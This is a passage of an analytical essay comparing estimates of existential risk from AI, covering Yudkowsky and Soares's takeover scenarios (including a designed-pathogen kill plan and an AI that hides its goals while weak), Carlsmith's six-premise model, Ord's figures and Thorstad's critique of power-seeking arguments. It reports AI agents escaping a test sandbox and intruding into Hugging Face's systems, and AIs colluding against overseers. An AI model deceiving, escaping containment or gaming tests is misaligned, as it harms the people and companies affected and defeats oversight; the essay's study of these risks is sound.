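Alex Turner used to agree with most of this. Turner, an alignment researcher who recently resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that in late 2021 he had put the chance of doom at around 80–85% if AGI was developed. In early 2022 he met another researcher, Quintin Pope, whose drafts persuaded him that the arguments for alignment being difficult contained real confusions. The two went on to develop shard theory, which holds that a learner's values grow out of the particular situations in which it was rewarded. On this view, how a person picks up values over a lifetime is a better guide to AI training than how evolution shaped the species, and plenty of people do grow up caring about roughly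 what their parents hoped they would.

Turner now thinks that technical alignment has gone "super awesome", and that Yudkowsky got some points wrong and hasn't acknowledged it. But he still accepts that a superintelligence could kill everyone, thinks companies are developing AI too quickly, and wouldn't call what they are doing safe. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether training can produce an AI that doesn't want to kill everyone.

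It is hard to settle how much the good behaviour of today's chatbots should reassure anyone, because both sides expect it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system would behave well while it was weak, whatever its goals were, so good behaviour is only weak evidence against their view, though it can't be evidence for it either. Their positive evidence is mostly human evolution. Yudkowsky says this is the only case we have of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, and he is right that sceptics shouldn't ignore it. But it is a single case, in which the process had no foresight and nobody was checking the results. That is enough to show that training could go badly wrong, but not nearly enough to show that it almost always would.

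### Why almost any goal would be fatal

The argument that a superintelligence with unintended goals would cause human extinction rests on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an intelligent system could in principle pursue almost any goal, so a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be kind. Instrumental convergence is the tendency for very different goals to require the same means. An AI that wants to make paperclips could make more of them by acquiring resources, preventing people from switching it off, and using the atoms in human bodies, even if it hated no one. The same is true for nearly anything else it might want in large quantities.

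To show how an AI could succeed, Yudkowsky usually describes one that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture becomes a microscopic factory, whose products spread through the atmosphere into people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since he expects it to think of something better.

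People who see extinction as the default often picture a vast space of possible goals, only a tiny region of which is good for humans. MacAskill replies that most directions in which you could fire a gun would miss the target, but this tells you little about your chances if you are aiming. His reply seems decisive against the argument from numbers alone. Rescuing that argument requires adding that developers aim very poorly, and it then depends again on the claim about training.

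MacAskill also denies that an AI with the wrong goals must try to take over. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips but is averse to risk would prefer a guaranteed quantity of resources to an even chance of double or nothing. It might therefore prefer to work for humans for a reliable salary.

A toy calculation shows when this would help. Suppose the AI values a share *s* of all resources at √*s*. Humans offer it a guaranteed share, but it could instead attempt a takeover that gives it everything with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. It accepts the offer if √*s* is greater than *p*, that is, if *s* is greater than *p*². With a 50% chance of success, it would accept any share over 25%, whereas an AI indifferent to risk would require more than half. But if the first AI had a 99% chance of success, it would refuse anything below about 98%.

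Bensinger's reply fits these numbers. He says takeover need not be the risky option for an AI that could lose everything if people replaced it with a newer system, even if it sounds risky to humans. And an AI strong enough to break its promises has no reason to keep them unless it values keeping promises for its own sake. So risk aversion might make deals possible with AI systems that have a real chance of losing a fight with humanity, but it offers very little protection against an AI that has no real chance of losing, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

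An AI takeover also might not kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the chance of extinction after a takeover is about 25%. If that is anywhere near right, even someone certain of takeover should doubt the book's claim that everyone would die. Permanent loss of control would still be an existential catastrophe.

### Only one attempt

Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures. When a plane crashes, investigators find out why, and the next planes are safer. Yudkowsky thinks humanity could solve alignment the same way if it had a century and unlimited retries. He argues that it won't get them, because the first time a sufficiently powerful AI has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to investigate. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from not having a second try.

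Researchers can experiment on weaker systems first, but a weak system can't kill everyone whatever its goals, so its makers never see what it would do if it could. Bensinger compares this to a ruler who says his general can't stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. Eventually the army is big enough. The general's good behaviour until then doesn't show what he will do now, because any earlier coup would have failed, and adding soldiers slowly doesn't change that. An AI system will also have changed by the time it is powerful enough.

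In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that there may be no clear warning beforehand, and that the world might well respond unproductively even if everyone saw the danger. He also accepts that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that humanity can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which he rejects.

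I think this is the most important distinction in the debate. A surgeon performing a new operation has one attempt with each patient, but she has usually learned a lot from other operations. If experience with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, the one-attempt premise could be true without making failure likely.

MIRI replies that its critics have described its position unfairly. Bensinger says MIRI considers safety work insufficient, and that nobody there thinks it irrelevant. MacAskill accepted the correction but asked in the discussion that followed, if the question is how much work is enough, how anyone can be so confident that all future safety work, including work done with the help of advanced AI, will fall short.

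Bensinger considers a process in which humans align an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. Partly paraphrasing a colleague, he expects the AI helpers to be useless, because some will be as stumped as the humans and others will be confidently wrong. Any that are clever enough to do the job may also see that it isn't in their interest. He thinks aligning a superintelligence requires a deep new understanding of how minds work, and that any AI capable of supplying one is already dangerous.

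This last step might be right, but it is a guess about the order in which abilities will arrive, as is MacAskill's optimism. AI systems already do some things far better than people and others far worse, so it isn't obvious why they should become able to do good alignment research only when they are also able and inclined to sabotage it.

### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

MacAskill's process would take time, so the speed of AI progress matters a great deal to him. The central story of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about Sable, an AI that becomes much more capable when its makers use a new technique to run it on all their chips at once. Sable plans its escape and secretly puts its aims into the weaker version that the company releases. It eventually engineers a disease that gives people cancer, so that humanity will give it enormous computing power to search for cures, and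 all humans die once Sable no longer needs them.

Alexander thinks the new technique rigs the story's outcome. He expects many competing AI systems to improve gradually over years, giving companies some time to catch dangerous ones. But to him, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to imagine a single AI that goes from harmless to frightening too fast for anyone to notice. If so, he says, this is their main disagreement with everyone else, and they should have spent more time defending it. He has argued with them about it and still doesn't understand why they believe it.

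Bensinger responds that the Sable story is a gradual scenario, in which AI progress stalls at around human level. Sable's big run is modelled on a real event, the sharp improvement of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. He says jumps of that size happen regularly and add up to a smooth curve over time. In any case, he doesn't think gradual progress would help much, and compares it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

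He adds that nobody should be confident progress will be gradual. Christiano, who did more than anyone to popularise the idea, gave a sudden takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he later lost. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the world will get three to five years of progress in a single year, and he gives a 10–20% chance to something much larger.

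These are good reasons to take a sudden jump seriously, but they justify a 95% chance of catastrophe only if the gradual scenarios are nearly hopeless too. Yudkowsky and Soares think they are, so their confidence depends less on the speed of AI progress than Alexander supposes, and more on the belief that extra time and practice won't produce the understanding that alignment requires.

### Many ways to fail

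Yudkowsky's list is long partly because he is answering many proposals, and he thinks each fails for a different reason. Asking humans to rate an AI's behaviour teaches it to exploit the raters' mistakes. Setting several AI systems to watch one another fails if they can make a deal that excludes humans. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He estimates that within two years of the first developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it, so a company that solved the problem would still have to worry about the companies that hadn't.

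Some argue that catastrophe is nearly certain because safety requires many things to go right, and any one mistake could be enough for disaster. In their view, an AI system's goals must be good and stay good as the system reflects and improves itself, and even the least careful developer must achieve this.

But this way of counting can mislead. Safety measures can back one another up, so that monitoring catches a warning sign that testing missed, or one company's controls stop a system that would have escaped another's. Disaster would then require several things to go wrong. In an argument with Bensinger, who later published the messages, Buck Shlegeris complained that people at MIRI often mishear their critics. When someone says that things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, they hear a plan that is supposed to guarantee success. Refuting a guarantee is much easier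 than showing that many partial protections will all fail.

Bensinger's case against MacAskill illustrates the difficulty. He lists the assumptions he thinks MacAskill's optimism depends on, such as that alignment is fairly easy and that even the least careful companies will behave responsibly. He says it is hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them hold, which would leave at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he wasn't arguing against one. He is surely right. Pointing out that optimistic assumptions might be false can justify raising an estimate from 1% to 10% or 20%, but raising it to 95% requires a positive reason to think they are false.

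Yudkowsky may have such reasons. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one reader is sure that Yudkowsky has more detailed intuitions behind his pessimism, but says he hasn't articulated them and they "aren't really accessible to me". His intuitions deserve some weight because he has thought about the problem for more than twenty years, but others who have thought about it for a long time, including Christiano, have different ones.

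Bensinger thinks too much of this argument is about the size of the risk. He told Shlegeris that whether the risk is 20–50% or something worse matters far less than whether people agree that the situation is crazy, companies are irresponsible and governments should get involved. Shlegeris didn't dispute that those claims matter most for decisions. He objected that the book centers on the much stronger claim that superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, which he and MacAskill think it fails to justify.

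### Yudkowsky, Soares and effective altruism

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call Yudkowsky the AI safety community's "central figure". They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in presenting the most extreme of those critics as representative. But Yudkowsky has clearly been influential. Alexander credits Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing a remarkable number of gifted students into AI safety. Turner came across it in 2016, and it led him to LessWrong, where he learned about superintelligence the following year.

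Many of the people he drew in no longer share his conclusions, and he has a low opinion of their work. *AGI Ruin* describes AI safety as a field that makes no real progress and couldn't recognise progress if it happened. He wrote that spending a billion dollars on it would produce mostly noise. Since effective altruists supply much of the field's money, he is criticising one of their main projects. MIRI told Alexander that it could offer a funder "moral clarity". Alexander took this as a contrast with people like himself, who think there is a 5, 15 or 30% chance of catastrophe and look for the least bad incremental policies.

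MacAskill says that he and several of the safety researchers closest to effective altruism, including Christiano, Greenblatt and Shlegeris, think takeover risk is "high, but not extremely high", between 1% and 40%. They favour doing many things that each help a little. He says he is agnostic about whether it is good for the world that Yudkowsky and Soares are spreading their message. One of his worries comes from a conversation with a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor took AI takeover very seriously but assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, thought this would never happen, and was annoyed to be asked.

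Bensinger at first read MacAskill's review as a call to race towards superintelligence, and apologised when others told him that this was wrong. MacAskill accepted that his review might have sounded too calm, and said he was happy to call the current situation "f-ing crazy". The two agree more with each other than with someone who thinks AI takeover is science fiction.

Few people in the movement seem to be as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares. An EA Forum post, *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, sorts experts into worriers, dismissers and doomers, who often give probabilities above 95%. It describes most people working on AGI safety or policy as worriers, though this is one person's guess from some years ago. Similarly, in the February 2026 summit survey, few respondents gave 70% or more and none went above 95%, the bottom of the range that Alexander attributes to MIRI.

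## How do effective altruists arrive at estimates between the extremes?

Most people who give middling estimates think AI could permanently disempower humanity, but only if several things went wrong, some of which might well not happen. One way to estimate the risk is to list the things that would have to go wrong, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in 2021 and got about 5% for the period up to 2070. A year later he put the figure above 10%. Toby Ord used a much rougher argument to reach his estimate of one in ten for the next century.

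### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans to pursue objectives and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over humans. He worries that they would seek power because it is useful for many different objectives, an idea known as instrumental convergence. They might then resist human attempts to stop them, whereas contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup.

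His argument has six premises, all about the period before 2070. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
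| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

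Carlsmith took the feasibility figure mainly from other forecasting work and invited readers to substitute their own. He thought incentives would be strong because planning and an understanding of the world are useful for many jobs. His 20% doubt was mostly that collections of narrow tools might do those jobs instead.

He found the difficulty of alignment the hardest to judge. Because developers have little direct control over a system's objectives, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and developers can limit those. Training hard against visible power-seeking might also help a lot. A system could pretend to be safe, but it would need to care about what happened after its release, expect to gain from waiting, and fool people looking for exactly this deception.

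Carlsmith assigned 65% to damage passing the $1 trillion threshold, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected many developers, some of them careless, and was pessimistic about international cooperation. On the other side, developers would have strong reasons to avoid a mistake that large, and they would probably have had warning from smaller failures.

Permanent disempowerment is another big step from there. After a serious failure, companies might recall products and governments might ban some kinds of system. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, perhaps further than was wise. But AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from its failures, or safe systems might cost so much more that careful developers fall behind. His 95% for the last premise allows a small chance that AI systems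 take power and create a good future anyway.

The product leaves out AI takeovers in which one of the premises is false, as well as catastrophes in which humans misuse obedient AI. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version Carlsmith first posted for feedback, complained that he was treating a 5% chance of one kind of scenario as a 5% chance of any power-seeking catastrophe. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for the missing scenarios, but he considers that change negligible given how uncertain the estimate is. With low and high guesses for the premises, the product ranges from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

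### How far the answer moves

The table below raises each of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points, except the last, which can rise by only five.

| Premise | Original | Raised | Total if only this premise rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 75% | 5.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 6.4% |
| Damage | 65% | 75% | 5.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 6.4% |
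| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 5.4% |
| All six together | | | 12.7% |

Each change has little effect on its own, but together they more than double the total. If the probability of every premise rises by twenty percentage points, capped at 100%, the total is 26%. If each falls by ten, it is 1.6%. So two people can accept the same argument, disagree only moderately about each premise, and still reach very different estimates.

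In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%, but he did not explain why. An earlier exchange with Soares may partly explain the change. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes Carlsmith's replies, Soares doubted that many AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising his probability of disempowerment for this reason. That probability would have to rise from 40% to about 78% to bring the total to 10% on its own, so he probably changed his mind about something else as well.

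Progress in AI could explain much of the increase. If someone becomes certain that people can build these systems before 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so, but keeps Carlsmith's other four probabilities, her total nearly doubles to 9.9%. She doesn't have to become more pessimistic about alignment or about how society will respond. This seems relevant in 2026, when companies are competing to sell AI agents and the summit's respondents typically expect AGI in the early 2030s.

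Carlsmith has also accepted a criticism in the other direction, that his report paid too little attention to whether an AI that is not yet overwhelmingly powerful would find a takeover worth the risk.

### Reasons to distrust a very high number

Some of Carlsmith's doubts are about the whole exercise. The people he talks to about AI risk are mostly friends and colleagues who care about it a lot, and he admits he chose to work on it too. He expects this to distort his thinking in ways he can't easily correct.

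The available arguments are probably skewed as well. Someone who fears AI takeover may spend years working out how it could happen, while someone who finds the idea silly will usually drop it after an afternoon. A newcomer who reads everything available will therefore find many more careful arguments for danger than against it, even if everyone is honest. Social pressure can make this worse. A researcher whose friends and employer all think the risk is high has personal and professional reasons to avoid concluding that it is low, and may also give too much credit to a colleague's weak argument because it supports the group's work.

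The arguments also depend on concepts, such as "planning", "objectives" and "seeking power", that describe humans fairly well but may not fit neural networks. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gave some probability to the idea that treating AI systems roughly as rational agents is misguided. A mistake like that could affect every step that treats them this way, and checking each step separately might not reveal it. Carlsmith also suspects that detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

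These are good reasons not to be 95% confident of doom, but much weaker reasons to think the risk is tiny. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and knowing that there is a selection effect doesn't show how much to adjust for it.

Carlsmith suggested a shorter argument to Soares that shows how a person might weigh such doubts. Ask how likely AGI is by 2070, and then how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what happens next. Suppose someone is sure that AGI is coming and gives MIRI a one-in-five chance of being right that catastrophe is 95% likely. If MIRI is wrong, she thinks the chance is 5%. Her overall estimate is

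0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23,

or 23%. She thinks MIRI is probably wrong, but most of her estimate comes from the possibility that it is right. A middling number can therefore reflect uncertainty between two very different pictures of AI, neither of which implies a middling risk.

### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Soares praised Carlsmith's report as clear and well reasoned, but thought its estimate was far too low. People like to appear reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step of an argument a probability somewhere near 50%. Three steps at 50% multiply to 12.5%, and six multiply to under 2%, whatever the argument is about. Soares called this the multi-stage fallacy and worried that it accounted for most of Carlsmith's result.

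Multiplying probabilities can also miss routes to catastrophe. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity when there was little money in it. Carlsmith replied that he had thought about such cases and didn't believe they made up close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Even if they did, his 5% estimate would only rise to 10%.

A more serious problem is that the steps may be closely linked. If companies have already deployed AI systems that do a trillion dollars of damage, the world is probably handling AI badly in general, which makes further failures more likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they should already account for this. But it is hard to imagine what one would believe after several alarming events, and Carlsmith admits that he may not have done this accurately.

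Soares recommends also listing what would have to go right. In an example with numbers he warns aren't his own, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent, safety-conscious research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly recommends considering which good and fairly stable situations humanity could reach, and how likely it is to reach them.

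This exercise has the opposite bias, as Carlsmith pointed out. Humanity might survive without all three. If it still had a 40% chance when at least one was missing, its overall chance of survival would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.40 ≈ 0.54.

Anyone can get a low probability for almost anything by listing things it supposedly requires and multiplying their probabilities, so it matters whether it really requires them. Multiplying is right for Carlsmith's example, the claim that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks an AI catastrophe also has some separate requirements: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

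Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, so the number of steps may not have mattered much. This is weak evidence, though, because he was used to the longer version and was trying to keep the two consistent.

Soares's own numbers are better evidence of how much a longer argument lowers an estimate. Going quickly through Carlsmith's six premises, he gave them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. The three-premise version gave him 77%, only eight points higher, whereas he and Carlsmith are 64 points apart on the same six premises. Even a much longer chain doesn't have to produce a tiny number. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an EA Forum post from 2026, considers eleven claims, any one of which would prevent doom if true. Multiplying the probabilities that each is false gives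 42% before adjusting for other people's opinions, compared with 0.05% if each probability were 50%.

Soares is right that a low estimate reached by multiplying probabilities isn't good evidence of a low risk, because it may only result from someone's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. But this objection isn't evidence that the risk is high. His case for that depends on his beliefs about alignment and human institutions.

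Soares and Carlsmith differ most on alignment difficulty, which Soares puts at 90% and Carlsmith at 40%, and on disempowerment, which Soares puts at 95% and Carlsmith at 40%. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for only these two premises, his total would rise from 5% to 27%.

Soares thinks alignment could fail even if it isn't harder than anything humanity has ever solved, because it only has to be too hard to solve in the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one. He expects this period to be chaotic, and thinks a company might catch its system planning to kill everyone and still carry on. Carlsmith thinks a company head who saw such a plan would react much more strongly. He also expects researchers to have years of work with increasingly capable systems, learning about the real problem and getting more and more help from AI. And he gives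 some weight to the possibility that AI systems mostly do what people train them to do.

### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Ord used a short argument rather than multiplying a long list of premises. He saw a substantial chance that AI would outperform humans at almost everything within the century. Humans would then lose the abilities that let them control their future. Nobody yet knew how to ensure that the new systems shared human values. He put the chance of catastrophe at about one in five if AGI arrived during the century. An even chance of AGI arriving would give his overall figure of one in ten.

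*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that his estimates are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". They are useful mainly for comparison. He put the risk from engineered and natural pandemics together at about one in 30, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each. His estimate for AI is therefore more than half of the total existential risk, which The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* reports as one in six.

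Ord's estimate of one in ten already allows for people's efforts to reduce the danger. He expected governments and researchers to take AI risk more seriously as AI became more powerful, and said his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and spending would stay as they were. If he thought those efforts would halve the risk, for example, his estimate without them would be 20%. His 10% therefore doesn't imply that the efforts are unnecessary. Carlsmith's figure also allows for a response, because his probabilities for damage and disempowerment depend on how well people learn from earlier failures.

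Ord returned to his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in February 2024. He said that none of the numbers had moved very far and that the changes in AI had no clear overall direction. When he wrote his book, the leading systems learned to win games against opponents and had no information about human values. Language models, by contrast, had been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including a great deal about ethics. Ord said this shifted the problem from telling AI what people value to making it care. He added that language models weren't agents by nature, so the takeover scenario in his book didn't directly apply to them.

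But the largest technology companies had begun racing one another, and Ord worried that they would push their labs to cut corners. He counted governments' much greater interest in the risk as good news. This was a fair balance at the time, but one of the reassuring points is now weaker. Ord noted that people would probably be able to turn language models into powerful agents, and companies have since done so on a large scale. His estimate needn't be higher now, since these agents still start out with extensive knowledge of human values, but the risk he described in 2020 looks more relevant than it did in early 2024.

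### How people read the evidence of 2025 and 2026

By 2026 there was a lot of evidence about how capable AI systems behave, and it was mixed. Some of it is reassuring, because the most widely used models usually do roughly what people ask. People who worried about AI in the 2000s and 2010s often feared that a system would take an instruction literally and pursue it to a disastrous extreme, because no one could specify everything humans care about. Today's models usually understand what people leave unsaid in a request. Carlsmith gave some probability to AI systems just doing what people train them to do, and this behaviour is some evidence for that.

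On the other side, in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Understanding what people want evidently wasn't enough to make the agents respect it. Ord had described this gap between knowing about ethics and caring about it in 2024.

The incident suggests that companies can find a system attractive to run and still fail to foresee what it will do, which supports Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty. But people discovered the intrusion and responded to it, and it caused far less than a trillion dollars in harm. This fits Carlsmith's expectation that AI failures would grow more severe over time and that humans would contain at least some of them.

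Suppose someone reacts to the incident by raising her estimate for alignment difficulty from 40% to 60%, but lowering her estimate for disempowerment from 40% to 30% because she now expects more warning. Carlsmith's total rises only from 5.1% to 5.8%. Someone can therefore learn a lot from the incident and still hardly change their P(doom).

Warnings help only if people act on them, and Soares predicted that humanity would waste any it got. His example was COVID-19, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics. He bet that it wouldn't lead the world to ban risky research on viruses. Ord's later review of the pandemic partly supports him. Ord said biosecurity experts had expected a burst of spending followed by neglect, but in Britain and the United States even the burst was disappointing. Carlsmith also found the example fairly compelling, but he thought that if a rogue AI killed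 50 million people and everyone knew it, many governments would react drastically, perhaps by banning research or even threatening to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that something this vivid might be enough, but thought it unlikely that an AI would be able to do that much harm but no more.

The Hugging Face intrusion was much milder than either man's example, so it can't settle their disagreement, but it did get attention. The EA Forum writer who gives 17.42% says the recent incidents have made him more hopeful that people could spot and stop a misaligned AI, because companies and officials have started trying to prevent a repeat. He now puts the chance of that at 30%. He also says the past year has disproved the idea that AI could jump from harmless to deadly without warning. That claim is too strong, since warnings from today's systems don't rule out a sudden jump later.

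Despite this, his overall estimate went up from 3.38% in 2025. The headline makes it sound as though a year of bad news had made him five times as worried, but his arithmetic shows something else. His own model of the risk gave 37.5% in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026. What changed more was how heavily he discounted it. In 2025 he had reduced it more than tenfold, partly because people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world and partly because AI developers and officials didn't seem alarmed. He now thinks both adjustments were mistakes. He keeps only one, which gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Their median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so his new estimate is

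0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% ≈ 17.4%.

If he had applied the new method to his old 37.5%, he would have got about 15.5%, so only about two of the 14 percentage points come from what he learned about AI over the year. The other 12 come from changing his mind about whom to trust. He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary, and with the 80% weight he gave superforecasters in 2025, the answer would be about 9%. The estimates he combines also cover slightly different outcomes. The superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, while he also seems to count some terrible futures in which people survive.

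Some people with middling views, such as Paul Christiano, have come to sound more worried without publishing a new estimate. Holden Karnofsky said in July 2025 that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as it could, but he gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if humanity stayed reckless. A middling estimate therefore needn't come from confidence in companies or governments. Soares has a similarly low opinion of how humanity is doing but is far more pessimistic about the outcome.

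Ord seems less convinced than many of his colleagues that the danger is close. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed him on 2 July 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion. Ord took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but thought AI systems improving themselves probably wouldn't set one off. He also thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away. A later arrival would leave more time for the response he assumes in his one-in-ten estimate.

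Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to work on the problem at Anthropic, an AI company, where his job was to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave. This work makes most sense if training can give an AI system good values, one of the questions he and Soares disagreed on most.

The incident also affected people outside the movement. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says that he used to worry much more about climate change than about AI, and that specialists had ready answers to the kind of arguments he made against AI risk. By October he had learned some of the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face intrusion and read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he found better than he had expected. He now wants as many people as possible to think seriously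 about the risk, but says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view of it.

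## Why do some think the risk is small, or that no number can be put on it?

Some researchers close to effective altruism put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, and in 2022 a group of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century even lower. People with low estimates may doubt that AI systems would seek enough power to threaten humanity, that AI will improve explosively, or that developers will lose control of it. Other critics object to the estimates themselves, because nobody has a tested method for calculating the odds of something that has never happened. It is hard to hold both positions, because an objection to all estimates also applies to low ones.

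### Would AI systems want that much power?

The philosopher David Thorstad co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, the book in which Carlsmith published a later version of his six-premise argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual reasoning establishes much less than it needs to. He distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
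2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

Thorstad calls the third claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks the argument for doom depends on it. He argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third claim doesn't follow from the second either, since most people want some money but few rob banks, and hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity.

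Defenders usually fill the gap by saying that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't enslave anyone to make people drink more. The argument works only if AI systems give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it overrides everything. He accepts that training often produces unintended goals. One system, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But these were very simple systems, and he thinks a model trained on nearly all of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes.

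To illustrate, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of how a system will act. Thorstad's argument would be stronger if it addressed the gap Ord described between knowing about ethics and caring about it. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk says the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for solutions to their test problems. Cheating on a test is very different from wanting to rule the world, so the incident is much better evidence for the second claim than for the third.

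Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. The best known is a 2021 theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues that, roughly, most possible sets of preferences favour keeping options open. Shutting down closes off every option, so most sets of preferences favour staying on.

In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of three other states. Shutdown comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings of these four states, so staying on is better in the other three quarters.

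Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave and spends its time on things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are still three states outside, the top-ranked state is in Dreamland about 97% of the time (100/103). By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. This seems silly because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But if so, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument depended on counting them.

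He makes a similar point about people. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but this doesn't make him lucky to want to help her. His upbringing and moral understanding made the harmful preferences unlikely, however many of them there are. Turner largely agrees about the limits of his theorem. He has warned against using it to predict what training will produce, and once wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper.

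These criticisms seem right about the theorem, but they do less to undermine a moderate estimate of the risk. Carlsmith's premise was that some deployed systems would try to disempower humanity, not that a wide range of intelligent agents would, and a few powerful systems might be enough. He also gave his premises probabilities instead of claiming to have proved them. If Thorstad persuaded someone to halve Carlsmith's figures for both alignment difficulty and damage, the total would fall from 5.1% to about 1.3%, which is still more than ten times the existential risk that Ord attributes to nuclear war. Thorstad thinks governments need a stronger argument than Carlsmith's before they act on existential risk from AI, and that doubts about that risk make work on poverty and global health look relatively better. Someone can accept the second point and still think a 1% chance of existential catastrophe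 deserves a lot of attention.

### Would AI keep getting smarter?

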